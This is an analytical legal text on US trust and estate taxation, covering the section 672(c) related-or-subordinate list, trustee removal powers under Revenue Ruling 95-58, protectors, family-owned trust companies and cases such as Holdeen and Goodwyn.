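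Judge Forrester, who had ruled on Klauber's trust in 1960, weighed extensive evidence of trustees' independence in the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975). Jonathan Holdeen was a New York lawyer and investor with a theory about letting money compound for centuries. He made some 186 agreements to create trusts, with his adult daughters or friends as trustees. About 50 were in dispute, all designed to last 500 or 1,000 years and then pay what they held to the State of Pennsylvania. The IRS argued that Holdeen still ran the trusts and that his daughter Janet Adams, who did most of the administration, was little more than his secretary.

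Some of Adams's notes supported the IRS. She wrote that she rarely made a move without consulting her father, and she repeatedly asked him to initial her proposals. But the notes also showed that he sometimes had little to do with the trusts. In February 1952 she asked how to calculate the rental income due to the beneficiaries, and he initialled an answer in July 1954. Adams bought securities without his direction. She merged several trusts at the suggestion of her brother and another trustee without consulting their father. One stockbroker testified that nobody else had authority over her accounts, and another testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Holdeen had none.

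Forrester concluded that Adams made the decisions and that Holdeen, who had about 30 years more investment experience, gave advice when she asked for it. He held that, with a few exceptions, Holdeen did not owe tax on the trusts' income for 1951 to 1957. The exceptions included early trusts in which Holdeen had kept a written right to appoint a new trustee and change the beneficiaries' shares.

*Holdeen* is more useful for deciding what evidence to gather than for understanding the presumption. Forrester asked whether Holdeen controlled the trustees and gained financially from it, and did not discuss whether Holdeen's daughters had overcome a presumption of subservience. Still, a family trying to show that a relative is not subservient would probably want the same kind of proof: records of decisions the settlor did not initiate, accounts she could not operate, and preferably a few occasions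 on which the trustee refused her requests. Refusals would help because a trustee who has never had to disagree with the settlor may find it hard to prove that he would.

### The half rule

Section 674(c) allows no more than half of the trustees to be people who are both on the list and subservient to the settlor. The following examples assume that nobody has disproved the presumption that the mother's siblings are subservient.

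| Trustees | On the list and presumed subservient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | 1 of 1 | Fails |
| Brother, bank | 1 of 2 | Passes |
| Brother, sister, bank | 2 of 3 | Fails |
| Brother, sister, bank, friend | 2 of 4 | Passes |

In the third example, the trust passes if the family can show that the sister makes her own decisions, because only one of the three trustees is then subservient. A settlor who wants to pay tax on the trust's income, as some do, might choose those three trustees deliberately, but she would be relying on a presumption that evidence can rebut.

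The rule is applied by counting trustees, regardless of how they vote. If the brother and the bank must agree on every payment, the brother cannot force a payment that the mother wants, but he can block any payment she dislikes. Refusing money to the son is also a way of controlling who gets it. The friend in the last example also counts as independent under the rule, even if that friend has consistently agreed with the mother since school.

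Some trust documents contain their own version of the rule. In a private letter ruling, the Internal Revenue Service (2002) described a trust that kept people on the list from deciding on payments during the settlor's lifetime if they would make up more than half of the trustees with that power. This limit applied whether or not they were subservient. If there were too many, those who had served longest had priority, and as a last resort the eldest did. This is stricter than section 674(c), but the family doesn't have to prove that a trustee isn't subservient.

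### Whether the proof helps under Revenue Ruling 95-58

Suppose the mother and her brother have not spoken for twenty years. For income tax purposes, that is good evidence that he would not be subservient as trustee. Does it also mean that, under Revenue Ruling 95-58, she can safely keep a power to appoint him?

Showing that the brother is not subservient probably does not satisfy the ruling's condition, because he is on the list either way. Congress also limited the presumption, and the chance to rebut it, to income tax provisions. In its 2002 letter, the Internal Revenue Service quoted the presumption while discussing the estate tax but did not rely on it to reach its conclusions.

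The opposing argument is that the ruling refers to section 672(c) without excluding its last sentence, and that the court in *Vak* cared about whether the settlor could choose people who would do what he wanted. But a removal power covers everyone the settlor could appoint. If the trust document allows any relative, proving that one estranged brother is independent achieves little, because the mother could have chosen her sister or her assistant. Her executors would have to prove that people who never served as trustee were independent.

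A clause allowing her to appoint "any relative who is not subservient" would have the same difficulty, and would leave a court to decide after her death what the clause had allowed. Evidence about the brother might have some value if the case went to court under the general law, but under the reasoning in *Wall*, the issue would be whether she had a legal right to direct him, not whether he was likely to do what she asked.

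The ruling is more lenient about people who are not on the list. Soled and Gans read it as a promise by the IRS not to allege a secret side agreement between settlor and trustee, provided that the trust document prohibits successors who are on the list. They also think Judge Nims was wrong to suggest in *Wall* that such an agreement could bring a trust into the settlor's estate, because it would not give the settlor the legally enforceable right that *Byrum* requires. If they are correct, choosing a friend who will do what the settlor asks carries no more estate tax risk than choosing a bank that will not.

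### Hard cases

The table applies section 672(c) to nine people and institutions that a settlor might want to appoint. "Settled" means the section's wording or a published ruling gives a clear answer.

| Possible trustee | On the list? | Reason and authority | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niece | No | The list covers the settlor's siblings and the settlor's own descendants, but not the siblings' descendants | Yes, by the wording |
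| Son-in-law | No | The only relative by marriage on the list is the spouse. He would be on it if he worked for the settlor | Yes, by the wording |
| Separated spouse | No, if they live apart | The list requires living together. For income tax, section 672(e) may still treat the spouse's powers as the settlor's | Partly: "living with" has no definition |
| Best friend | No | Friendship is not a listed relationship | Yes, by the wording |
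| Settlor's lawyer or accountant | No, if in independent practice; yes, if on the settlor's payroll | An outside adviser is not an employee. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service declined to rule on a family lawyer's other ties | Mostly |
| Business partner | Not as a partner | A partner who is also an employee of a company in which the settlor's votes matter is on the list | Depends on the facts |
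| Company director who is not an employee | No | Revenue Ruling 66-160: a director is not an employee merely because he is a director | Yes |
| Bank in which the settlor holds 3% of the shares | Usually not | The holding must be significant for voting control, and neither statute nor regulation gives a percentage | No |
| Adult child who is also a beneficiary | Yes, unless adverse | Whether the child is adverse depends on the power and on the child's share of the trust | No |

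Whether a business partner is on the list can depend on the legal form of the business. If the mother and a colleague own a company equally and both draw salaries from it, the colleague is on the list even if they call each other partners, because he is an employee of a corporation in which she holds half the votes. He would not be on it if the two of them were partners in an ordinary partnership that employed neither of them.

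Whether the bank is a related or subordinate party depends on who else owns its shares. A 3 percent holding in a bank with thousands of small investors gives the mother little influence over its management. But if two rival families each held 48.5 percent, her 3 percent would decide every contested vote. Any shares the trust owned in the bank would count as well. If the bank were a related or subordinate party, all its employees would be too, so she could not solve the problem by appointing one of its officers as an individual trustee.

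In the 2002 letter, a settlor's three children wanted a trust company that they owned to serve as trustee of their trusts. A "Distributions Committee" would make every decision about payments. Its members had to be directors of the company, but could not be employees of it, beneficiaries, or related or subordinate to any settlor or beneficiary. They would serve for two years, and the board could dismiss them only for malfeasance or bad faith. The children proposed E as the sole initial member. E was a director of the company and the lawyer for the settlor, the children and other family members, and a family's lawyer is not on the list of related or subordinate parties.

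The Internal Revenue Service ruled that being a director did not put E on the list. It refused to rule on "any other relationship E may have", which presumably included the one between lawyer and client. It also ruled that the children's power over the board did not give them control over the payments for estate tax purposes. The family could therefore go ahead, but without assurance about E's work for them. The wording of the list favours E, since a lawyer in private practice is not a client's employee. Yet the list includes a gardener whom the family employs one day a week, and he may have less to lose by annoying the family than a lawyer who gets most of his fees from it.

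The adult child is the hardest of the nine to classify. Suppose the mother appoints her daughter as sole trustee, with discretion to pay herself or her brother. Every dollar she pays him leaves less for her, so she is probably an adverse party when it comes to paying him, and to that extent she is not a related or subordinate party. If she were trustee of a separate trust for her brother alone, she would be a related or subordinate party because she would have no interest in that trust.

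In the 2002 letter, the IRS described the settlor's children as related or subordinate to her even though they were beneficiaries, but it did not discuss whether they were adverse. The letter is weak evidence of the IRS's view because the trust document separately barred anyone who could receive payments from deciding on them. The mother would be unwise to rely on her daughter's being adverse anyway, because a trustee who can pay herself as much as she likes has a general power of appointment, which brings the property into her taxable estate. Limiting the payments to what she needs for her health, education, support or maintenance avoids that result.

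### The case for a fixed list, and the case against

A list lets people plan. The mother signs the trust document now, but the estate tax depends on the powers she has when she dies, perhaps thirty years later. Her lawyer can use the list to tell her today that a niece is acceptable and a sister is not, but can't predict whether the sister will still be doing as the mother asks in thirty years.

It also takes much less time and effort than the alternative. The IRS sent the first notices in the *Holdeen* litigation in November 1956. The trial took about three weeks in early 1971, in New York and Washington, and covered 19 test cases out of 92. Forrester gave his decision in February 1975, more than seven years after Holdeen died. He had to work through family correspondence, medical expenses and who had paid $3 a week for rooms in Brooklyn. Juries in two earlier cases had found that Holdeen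 did control several of the same trusts in 1945 and 1946. Both results may have been right, since his involvement changed, but no adviser could have predicted them.

Few estates would justify that effort, and the IRS lacks the resources to pursue many such cases. According to figures from Soled and Gans, the IRS audited 8.1 percent of the roughly 47,000 estate tax returns filed in 2008, and 0.4 percent of gift tax returns. If the law depended on family loyalties, the IRS would rarely find out about them, and families would have a reason to pretend to quarrel.

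Unlike section 672(c), most related-party rules in the tax code do not let relatives prove their independence. Soled and Gans give the example of a mother who bought 100 shares at $600 each and sells them to her daughter at the market price of $400. She cannot deduct her $20,000 loss because the buyer is her daughter, even if the daughter bargained hard or has not been home in years.

The argument against the list is that it poorly predicts who will obey the settlor. Gratitude, old friendship and the hope of future business can influence a trustee as much as kinship or employment. In *Holdeen*, the trustee Albert Kreulen was sometimes too embarrassed to collect the $3 rent because the tenant was Holdeen himself. Yet when Forrester considered a loan of more than $200,000 from Kreulen's trust to Holdeen, he counted Kreulen among the trustees who were not related or subordinate. The offshore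 trustees who followed the wishes of the Texas businessmen Sam and Charles Wyly were not on the list either.

The list also includes people who would never do the settlor a favour, such as an estranged brother or a daughter who has sued her. This is a less serious fault than missing a compliant friend. When a settlor is choosing a successor trustee under Revenue Ruling 95-58, the list rules out only a handful of relatives, employees and companies, and she can still appoint anyone else, including any trust company she doesn't partly own. But because she picks the trustee and the list is published, she can look specifically for someone compliant who is not on it.

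One remedy would be to let the IRS prove that someone outside the list is subservient, just as families can now prove that someone on it is not. That would cover the friend who always agrees, but it would also bring back disputes like *Holdeen* for every trust whose trustee is a friend, a lawyer or a small local bank. The mother would lose the assurance that makes the list useful to her.

### Soled and Gans's proposal

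Jay Soled and Mitchell Gans, law professors at Rutgers and Hofstra, object more to how little relationships matter under the gift and estate taxes than to the contents of the list. In their main example, a man creates a trust for his three daughters and gives the trustee unlimited discretion over payments. The trust is part of his estate if he is the trustee but not if his wife is, although she may well do what he would have done. They see the same gap in custodial accounts for children, where the money counts as part of the donor's estate if he dies as custodian before the child turns 21, but not if his wife is the custodian.

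They find it "virtually impossible to reconcile" the treatment of a relative whom the settlor names as trustee at the outset with the treatment of one whom she could appoint later. The worry about pressure on trustees partly explains the difference. If the mother names her brother at the outset and keeps no removal power, she cannot replace him if he stops cooperating. If she can appoint any relative at any time, she can keep replacing trustees until one of them cooperates. But a brother who is loyal to her needs no pressure, and the present rules do nothing about him if he is the first trustee.

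Soled and Gans want Congress to adopt a single definition of a related party for all gift and estate taxes, modelled on section 2704(c), which the IRS now uses in valuing certain property. The definition would cover people who are likely to be loyal to the taxpayer, those the taxpayer controls, and those who share the taxpayer's finances. A gift to a trust with a related party as trustee would be incomplete until an independent trustee took over. If that didn't happen before the settlor died, the trust would be part of the settlor's estate.

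Under this scheme the mother could no longer name her brother as first trustee without tax risk. If he were still in office when she died with $25 million in the trust, the whole amount would count as hers, and on the earlier figures her children would lose $6 million. If he resigned before her death and a bank replaced him, she would be making a gift of the trust's full value that day, including all its growth since 2026.

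One objection is that a trust with a related trustee should be taxed like an outright gift. A mother who gives land to her son may still influence what he does with it, yet nobody proposes to tax the land as hers when she dies. Soled and Gans reply that the son can sell the land, give it away or ruin it, so his control far outweighs any influence she has left. The beneficiaries of a trust have no such freedom, because the trustee decides what they get. Gifts are also harder to trace than trust property, which a trustee keeps separate. If the mother gives her son cash, the IRS can't find out decades later whether he saved or spent it.

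The practical point is convincing. The other reply shows that the trustee has control, but not that the settlor does. Soled and Gans say that a related trustee controls the payments and "by extension" the settlor does too, but that second step is what is in dispute. They add, without evidence, that "in the vast majority of cases" a settlor who appoints a relative is trying to keep control indirectly. People also appoint relatives because relatives know the children and may not charge a fee. Section 672(c) at least lets a family show that this is what happened. Under the proposal, the law would deem the settlor to have kept an interest, and evidence like Janet Adams's would make no difference.

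The proposal would not do much about friends either. In principle, its wording, anyone "apt to be loyal" to the taxpayer, would surely cover a best friend, but Soled and Gans's examples are descendants, ancestors and siblings. For control, they name companies in which the taxpayer has more than a 50 percent interest, whereas section 672(c) can cover a company in which the settlor has far fewer votes. They do not mention employees or professional advisers. A settlor who wanted a compliant trustee would still find one outside the family, and would have more reason to look there.

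They acknowledge that enforcement would also need work. Gift and estate tax returns already have a space for the recipient's relationship to the giver, but there is no civil penalty for leaving it blank. They want a penalty, more money for the IRS, and reports from people who receive large gifts. For valuing family companies, they propose counting relatives' shares together, though they concede that similar proposals going back decades had failed in Congress. The list in section 672(c) is the same in the February 2026 edition of the Internal Revenue Code as it was when they wrote about it in 2011.

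## Must the person who holds the removal power be independent?

US tax law generally does not require the person who holds the removal power to be independent. Under Revenue Ruling 95-58, a mother who creates a trust may hold the power herself, provided she can appoint only successors who are not related or subordinate to her. This condition restricts only her choice of successor. What should happen is less obvious when the holder is a beneficiary, whom the ruling does not mention, or a protector, whom somebody else may be able to dismiss.

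### A beneficiary who can replace the trustee

If the mother gives the removal power to her son, the question becomes whether the trust will count as part of his estate. Under section 2041 of the tax code, a person's taxable estate includes any property over which he held a general power of appointment when he died, which is a power to direct the property to himself, his estate, his creditors or his estate's creditors. The property is included even if he never used the power. Under the matching gift tax rule in section 2514, giving up the power during his life can count as a gift.

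Under the regulations, a beneficiary has a power of appointment if the trustee may pay him principal and he can dismiss the trustee at any time and appoint anyone, including himself. So if the son could make himself trustee of the mother's trust, and it held $25 million when he died, all of it would be included in his estate. With a $15 million exemption and no other property, his estate would owe $4 million in estate tax.

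Like the estate tax regulations for settlors, this example doesn't cover a person who can appoint anyone except himself. The IRS has addressed this case in private letters. The IRS (2005) considered an old family trust with two individual trustees, one of whom had asked a court to let the beneficiaries replace any later corporate trustee. Beneficiaries aged 35 or over who were eligible for payments would hold the power. A majority could dismiss the trustee without cause, but if only two people held the power, they would have to act together. No trustee could be related or subordinate to any of these beneficiaries. The IRS called this "the equivalent of" the power in Revenue Ruling 95-58 and concluded that no beneficiary would have a general power of appointment.

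To reach that result, the IRS had to read section 672(c) as if each beneficiary were the settlor, which changes who counts as related or subordinate. The son could not appoint his sister, his mother or his own employee, but he could appoint his mother's brother, because the section's list includes a person's siblings but not uncles. A drafter who wants to exclude the uncle has to also bar anyone related or subordinate to the mother.

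Two other terms in the 2005 clause would reduce the pressure on a trustee, though the IRS did not rely on them. The beneficiaries had to wait five years between replacements, so a new trustee could refuse requests during that time without fear of dismissal. The rule about acting together would also make it harder for the mother's son to win favours from the bank at his sister's expense, since she would have to sign the dismissal too. Section 2041 does not protect the sister, because it concerns whether the son could take the money, and a bank that favours him to keep its fees does not obviously give him a power to do that.

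The letters support the mother's trust less than they seem to. In the 2005 case the trustee could pay only for support, maintenance and education, and a beneficiary whose power is limited in that way usually has no general power of appointment even if he is the trustee. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201642027* (2016) involved the same kind of limit. It arose from a settlement between a family and six individual trustees, whom the beneficiaries accused of failing to communicate with them. A bank took over, and the adult beneficiaries gained a power to replace it without cause if a state court agreed. Again the successor could not be related or subordinate to them. Ezel, a tax research service that republished the letter, attributes the favourable result to the limit on payments. If that is correct, the restriction on successors may have been unnecessary. In the mother's trust, where the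 bank has full discretion, a favourable result would depend entirely on that restriction.

Private letter rulings bind the IRS only towards the taxpayers who asked for them, so the son would be relying on the agency's practice of treating beneficiaries like settlors, which it could drop. Lawyers include the restriction anyway, and it is little burden on the family. In the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201641020* (2016), for example, a daughter was to appoint successor trustees who were not related or subordinate.

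### What a protector owes the beneficiaries

If the mother gives the removal power to a friend as protector and keeps no say over what the friend does, she has no power for the IRS to attribute to her. Revenue Ruling 95-58 does not require the friend to be independent. Even a spouse may be acceptable in some arrangements. The IRS (2005) accepted a family's own trust company as an independent trustee for income tax purposes, although the patriarch's wife was the trust's protector. She also had to consent to payments while the trust owed him money.

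The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model statute that several states have adopted in some form, imposes no fiduciary duties on a protector whose only power is to appoint or remove trustees. The act uses the term "trust director" for a person who is not serving as trustee but has a power over the trust, such as a power to direct its investments. Trust directors generally owe the same duties as a trustee in a similar position, but the act does not apply to a "power to appoint or remove a trustee or trust director".

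The drafters gave their reason in an official comment, which the Colorado Bar Association (2018) reproduced in a review of the act. They had accepted a "compelling suggestion" that removal clauses were a common practice that "arose separately from the phenomenon of directed trusts". They added that, under existing law, the holder only has to obey any limits in the trust document, and need not show cause if there are none.

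This explains why the drafters left existing practice alone, but it does not show that the power to remove a trustee is less dangerous than the powers they regulated. A director who chooses investments can lose the trust's money, but a protector who can dismiss the trustee may influence investments, fees and payments.

A better argument for the exclusion is that fear of being sued would discourage people from using the power and leave bad trustees in place. Many holders are beneficiaries who want to get rid of an expensive bank, and they would be surprised to learn that a sibling could sue them for choosing the wrong replacement. This argument is fairly persuasive for beneficiaries, but much less so for a protector whose only job is to watch the trustee.

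The exclusion does not prove that a protector owes no duty. The drafters left the question to other law, which Sterk found unsettled. A settlor can also write a duty into the trust document. *Fla. Stat. 736.1405* makes this easier in Florida, because a settlor there can bring a removal power under the act by referring to it specifically. By contrast, the clause in the 2005 letter provided that the beneficiaries did not hold the power as fiduciaries.

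### Who can replace the protector?

The act's exclusion also covers a power to remove a trust director, so a person who can dismiss a protector may be as free of duties as the protector is. The mother could use that power to recover what she has given up. Suppose she names her friend Ruth as protector but can dismiss Ruth at will and take over the position. She then needs only two signatures to replace the bank. If she can instead appoint anyone except herself in Ruth's place, Ruth is in the bank's earlier position and can refuse the mother's requests only until the mother decides to replace her.

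Adding someone above Ruth to decide who is protector only moves the problem, since the mother may be able to replace that person too. Each extra level causes some delay and adds somebody who might refuse. But the chain has to end with a person or institution the mother cannot replace, which can be arranged in several ways.

The simplest option is for the trust document to name Ruth's successors in order. After signing, the mother has no more appointments to make and nothing to threaten anyone with. But people die, move away or lose interest, and a list of four friends in their sixties will not last as long as a trust for grandchildren. The mother also chose all of them.

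A committee that fills its own vacancies can last indefinitely. The IRS (2000) described one in a letter about four family trusts. The settlor's widow was its first member and could add one or two others. Each member could name a successor. If a member didn't, the remaining members would choose one, or the trustees would if no members remained. The committee could dismiss any trustee without cause and appoint anyone, including its own members.

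In practice the widow was the only member of the committees that could dismiss and appoint trustees. On the day her husband died, she dismissed the one trustee from outside the family and appointed her son. Later she removed each child as trustee of the other's trusts and appointed a different outsider. She then resigned from the committee for the son's trusts and named him as her successor, so he could dismiss the trustees who decided what he received.

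The IRS concluded that the widow did not have a general power of appointment, even though she could make herself trustee. One reason was that no trustee could take part in a decision to pay himself or his own descendants. The trusts were also old enough to be exempt from the 1979 ruling on removal powers. But the IRS gave no opinion on how she had used her power, because that was a question of fact. A self-perpetuating committee protects against outsiders, but it also makes bad members hard to remove, and nobody in that family could easily dismiss the widow.

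The settlor could also let a professional officeholder choose, such as the president of the state bar association or the senior partner of an accounting firm. The office outlasts its occupant, who probably has no interest in which child gets the money. However, a bar president has no obligation to take on the task and may know nothing about the family. An accounting firm may be more willing, but perhaps because the settlor is a client or the firm hopes to do the trust's tax returns.

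A court is the hardest of these for the mother to influence, because she can't dismiss the judge and her children can put their side of the case. But as with any petition to remove a trustee, the process costs money and takes time, and somebody has to start it. The 2016 settlement gave the court a smaller role. The beneficiaries needed its approval to dismiss the bank, but could fill the vacancy themselves if the bank resigned.

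A clause can combine these methods so that each covers for another's failure. Here is a simplified example for the mother's trust:

1. Ruth Adler is the Protector. If she stops serving, David Osei is the next Protector.
2. A serving Protector may name, in writing, a person to serve after everyone named in paragraph 1.
3. If the office is vacant for 60 days, any adult beneficiary may ask the court to appoint a Protector.
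4. The Settlor may not appoint, dismiss, pay or instruct a Protector.
5. No Protector or successor Trustee may be the Settlor, a beneficiary, or a party related or subordinate to any of them under section 672(c), reading that section as if each of them were the grantor.
6. The Protector may dismiss the Trustee without giving a reason, but must appoint a trust company in its place at the same time. The Protector may not use this power again for three years, except after a serious breach of trust.
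7. The Protector holds these powers as a fiduciary for all the beneficiaries. The court may remove a Protector who acts in bad faith or persistently neglects the office.

Paragraph 4 ends the chain for the mother, and paragraph 7 adds the duty that the Uniform Directed Trust Act omits. Paragraph 6's requirement to appoint a replacement resembles one in a trust document quoted on the website of the FTC, the US competition regulator. The settlor of that trust had a "duty to appoint a successor to any trustee that I remove". Without this requirement, a protector could remove an uncooperative trustee and leave nobody in place to say no.

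The clause still has weak points. The mother picked Ruth and David, and paragraph 5 does not exclude loyal friends. Ruth and David can pick loyal friends of their own. If the children think Ruth is doing whatever their mother wants, they have to prove bad faith in court, roughly the position they would be in with a trustee they disliked and no removal clause.

### Trust companies that a family owns

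Some very rich families set up their own company, known as a private trust company, to act as trustee. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the people who decide on payments, and the shareholders can usually change the rules for all of this. This raises the question of whether a settlor who owns the shares has kept the trustee's powers.

At first, the IRS answered this question case by case. In one letter, the IRS (2005) considered a patriarch who owned only non-voting shares in a company. A trust he had created held the voting shares. No more than half of the trust's trustees, and no more than half of the company's directors, could be related or subordinate to him, and he could not be a director. A distribution committee of one to three directors made all decisions about discretionary payments. No member could be a settlor, a beneficiary or the spouse of either, or be related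 or subordinate to a settlor or a current beneficiary. The IRS called these rules a "firewall" and ruled that the trusts would stay out of the patriarch's estate.

But committee members served "at the discretion of the Board of Directors". The arrangement in the letter about the patriarch whose wife was protector went further, because the company needed only one independent director, who could be the entire distribution committee. Four relatives on a board of five could have voted that director off the committee, though only another independent director could have filled the seat.

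The IRS's *Notice 2008-63* (2008) proposed a general ruling. According to the trade article *Private Trust Companies*, families had been waiting for one since 2005. The IRS aimed to treat families that used a company as trustee no better or worse than families that appointed individuals.

In the IRS's example, a married couple, A and B, have three children, C, D and E. The family owns all of the company's shares, and the company's distribution committee consists of A, C and D. None of them is independent of the family. Instead, members must stand aside from any trust of which they or their spouse are the settlor or a beneficiary, or which has a beneficiary they or their spouse must legally support.

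If A creates one trust for C and another for D, the rules work like this:

| Trust | Who must stand aside | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A's trust for C | A as settlor, C as beneficiary | D |
| A's trust for D | A as settlor, D as beneficiary | C |

C and D have an obvious opportunity to be generous to each other, so the proposed ruling depends on a ban on express or implied reciprocal agreements between family members. A written agreement would clearly violate the ban, but an implied one would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary goodwill between siblings.

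The company's rules also need protection from its shareholders. In the first version of the example, a state statute requires the distribution committee and its recusal rules, and the shareholders cannot override it. In the second version there is no statute, so the company has an "Amendment Committee" with sole authority to change those rules, the ban on reciprocal agreements and the rules about its own membership. The same authority covers the rule that only officers and managers may make decisions about staff, which prevents a shareholder from using her votes to have an employee on the distribution committee dismissed. A majority of the Amendment Committee must come from outside the family and must not be related or subordinate to any shareholder. With these safeguards, the IRS proposed to leave the trusts out of family members' estates even if one family member owned the whole company.

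The Amendment Committee is a sensible place for the independent people, because the family can run the company day to day while outsiders control the few rules that matter for tax. But the proposed ruling names only the first three members, A and two outsiders, and doesn't specify who chooses their successors. If the shareholders do, they can look for outsiders who will agree to the changes they want, so the committee's independence would depend on the shareholders' own.

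The proposal is stricter for income tax. The IRS would look through the company and treat the committee members who can act on a particular trust as its trustees. In A's trust for C, the only such member is D, who is A's child and has no stake in that trust. Unless the family could prove that D was not subservient, the trust would fail the half rule and lose the exception in section 674(c). The same arrangement could therefore keep the trust out of A's estate but leave A paying tax on its income.

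The IRS asked for comments by November 4, 2008, and expected to issue a final ruling afterwards, but it appears never to have done so. Ronald Aucutt, a past president of ACTEC, had warned that the draft contained many details without explaining which of them mattered. With so much money at stake, he thought, hardly any family would risk departing from them. Eighteen years later, families can copy the example closely and hope that the IRS still agrees with it, or ask for a letter ruling of their own.

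### Delaware's use of the federal list

State legislatures have also borrowed the section 672(c) list, but not always to test trustees. Delaware's 1997 Qualified Dispositions in Trust Act lets a settlor be a beneficiary of her own irrevocable trust and still keep the property from most of her creditors, which most states do not allow. This protection would make little sense if she could order the trustee to pay her, so one might expect the act to require an independent trustee.

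The current text of Delaware Code's *Qualified Dispositions in Trust* instead requires at least one trustee to be either a Delaware resident other than the settlor or an institution that may act as a trustee in the state and is under official supervision. That trustee must also do some of the trust's work in Delaware. The mother's brother could qualify if he lived in Wilmington and kept the trust's records there.

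The mother could also keep a right to replace the trustee, with no requirement that the successor be unrelated to her. The 2014 version of the act, shown in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 155*, contains the same unrestricted right. Since the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* became law in 1998, the act has also expressly allowed her to appoint a protector who can replace trustees. The protector need not live in Delaware or be under supervision.

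The act's definition of a qualified trustee does not exclude trustees who are related or subordinate to the settlor, though some lawyers describe the act as stricter. Kaplan (2023), in *2023 Amendment to Delaware’s Qualified Dispositions in Trust Act*, says the protection depends on a trustee who is not related or subordinate to the settlor. Including that restriction is prudent drafting, and a settlor who wants the benefit of Revenue Ruling 95-58 needs it for successor trustees.

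The list appears instead in a provision about spouses. Normally a settlor's husband can still reach the trust for alimony or a divorce settlement. Since August 2023 he has been able to give up that right by signing a consent, but the witness to his signature may not be the settlor or anyone related or subordinate to her. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB132*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, also used the list to restrict whom the settlor could appoint to represent beneficiaries. In some cases, the representative would have to be a fiduciary and could not be related or subordinate to her.

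So the mother's brother could be her trustee, even though he could not witness her husband's signature. But the act voids any "agreement or understanding" that gives her more authority over the trust than the act permits. If her brother promised to pay her whenever she asked, she could not enforce the promise, though she could remove him for breaking it.

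## How a settlor can rule through compliant appointees

A settlor who wants to run a trust from outside doesn't need a promise from the trustee. She can pick people who are likely to do what she wants and then let them know what that is. Suppose the trust document stops the mother from replacing the bank and gives that power to Ruth, the family's outside lawyer, as protector. The mother can still decide who gets the money:

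1. She chooses Ruth because Ruth is loyal to her and earns a good part of her living from the family.
2. Ruth replaces the bank with a small trust company that badly needs the $100,000 annual fee.
3. The mother tells Ruth that she would like the daughter to have $200,000 and the son to have nothing. Ruth passes this on to the company as a "recommendation".
4. The company makes the payment. It knows who can dismiss it, so Ruth never has to bring that up.

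Neither an outside lawyer nor an unconnected trust company is on the section 672(c) list, and each step can look innocent. Trustees often want to know what a settlor wants, and a sensible trustee will agree to most reasonable requests. The arrangement gives the mother control only if the company would agree to almost anything she asked, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would while her requests are reasonable.

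### A removal power that nobody uses

A long record without dismissals is to be expected whether Ruth never interferes or the company always obeys, because a threat of dismissal that works doesn't have to be carried out. The mother might point out that Ruth has not dismissed a trustee in twenty years, but Helen Wall never tried to replace her trustee either.

A trustee's record of serving for years without being dismissed can count slightly against independence. In a hypothetical group of 200 trustees, all the settlors have strong views about the payments. Half the trustees obey every request and half judge for themselves. Over ten years the settlors dismiss 2 of the obedient trustees and 20 of the independent ones. Of the 178 who remain, 98 are obedient, or 55 percent. The obedient share will rise in any group whose settlors dismiss independent trustees more often than obedient ones.

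The trustee's answers to requests are better evidence. If an independent trustee would refuse one request in twenty, and each decision is separate, it has less than a 1 percent chance of approving a hundred in a row. But a long run of approvals can still mislead, because a settlor who knows her trustee may ask only for what it will approve. So it also helps to find out who first proposed each payment, and whether the trustee decided before or after the money was spent.

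### *Estate of Goodwyn*

Some settlors can run a trust without any removal power. Hilton Goodwyn, a lawyer and property investor in Richmond, Virginia, created trusts for his sons and other relatives in 1943 and 1944. The U.S. Tax Court's *Estate of Goodwyn v. Commissioner* (1973) describes how he managed them. He or his wife served as trustee alongside his brother. His brother died in 1951, and the couple resigned in 1956, which left two lawyers, Lloyd Richards and Charles Russell, as the trustees. Russell received $50 a month.

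The trust documents gave Goodwyn no right to dismiss either man, and if one left, other people would choose the successor. For some of the trusts, those people were Goodwyn's wife and six others in whom he declared "most implicit confidence", including Richards and Russell.

Goodwyn decided what the trusts bought and sold, usually at what price, and how much each beneficiary received. His office kept a single set of books for all the trusts and his own property. From time to time the two lawyers, Richards and Russell, came in and signed blank cheques, which his employees filled in later. The court found no instance in which the lawyers had acted independently of him. Until a few years before Goodwyn's death, most of the beneficiaries knew them only as names on the cheques that came with his letters.

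Goodwyn died in 1962. His estate reported taxable property of about $750,000. The IRS put the figure at $5.8 million, mainly because it counted the trusts' property as his, and asked for another $2.3 million in tax.

Judge Quealy ruled for the estate on these trusts. He followed *Byrum*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided while the case was pending, and held that the tax required a legal right. Goodwyn could have kept such a right in the trust document, or perhaps obtained it by agreement with the trustees, but he had done neither. Richards and Russell had let him run everything, but they remained legally responsible for what he did on their behalf and could have taken control at any time.

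Quealy also objected on practical grounds that if obedience could count as control, courts would face the "insuperable problem" of deciding how much compliance by unrelated trustees was enough. He thought a settlor would rarely appoint trustees she expected to act against her wishes. Nearly every trustee complies to some extent, so a court would have to decide when ordinary respect for a settlor's wishes became a surrender of the trustee's own judgment.

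The estate did lose on another trust, which Goodwyn's wife had created in 1960. Its assets had grown by more than $850,000 that nobody could account for. Because Goodwyn made all the business decisions for the trusts, Quealy concluded that the money must have come from him and taxed it as gifts made shortly before death. Quealy used Goodwyn's practical control as evidence of where the money had come from, though he would not treat that control as a legal right.

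The IRS also lost on income tax. *Resurrection of "De Facto Trustee" Concept* (Akers, 2014), a commentary for estate planners, quotes the Tax Court's 1976 decision about the same family. The court held that the trusts qualified for section 674(c)'s exception for independent trustees, because the settlor's power had to be an enforceable right, "not merely the persuasive control" he might have over a receptive trustee.

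Quealy's problem is real, but he did not have to solve it. Goodwyn's trustees complied with everything, and a judge can hold that total obedience is control without deciding whether 90 percent obedience would be. Less than two years later, Judge Forrester also managed to sort through evidence about who ran Jonathan Holdeen's trusts, though it took a long trial. The better defence of *Goodwyn*, which also applies to the section 672(c) list, is that people can rely on a rule when planning if it doesn't depend on how a trustee behaves.

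### The Wylys' protectors

The Texas brothers Sam and Charles Wyly ruled through appointees on a much larger scale. They were directors of several public companies, including the craft retailer Michaels Stores, and were paid partly in stock options. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Abuses* (2006) describes how they moved options and warrants worth about $190 million to a network of 58 offshore trusts and companies between 1992 and 2005. In return they received annuities, promises of regular payments that would begin years later. Professional firms on the Isle of Man served as trustees.

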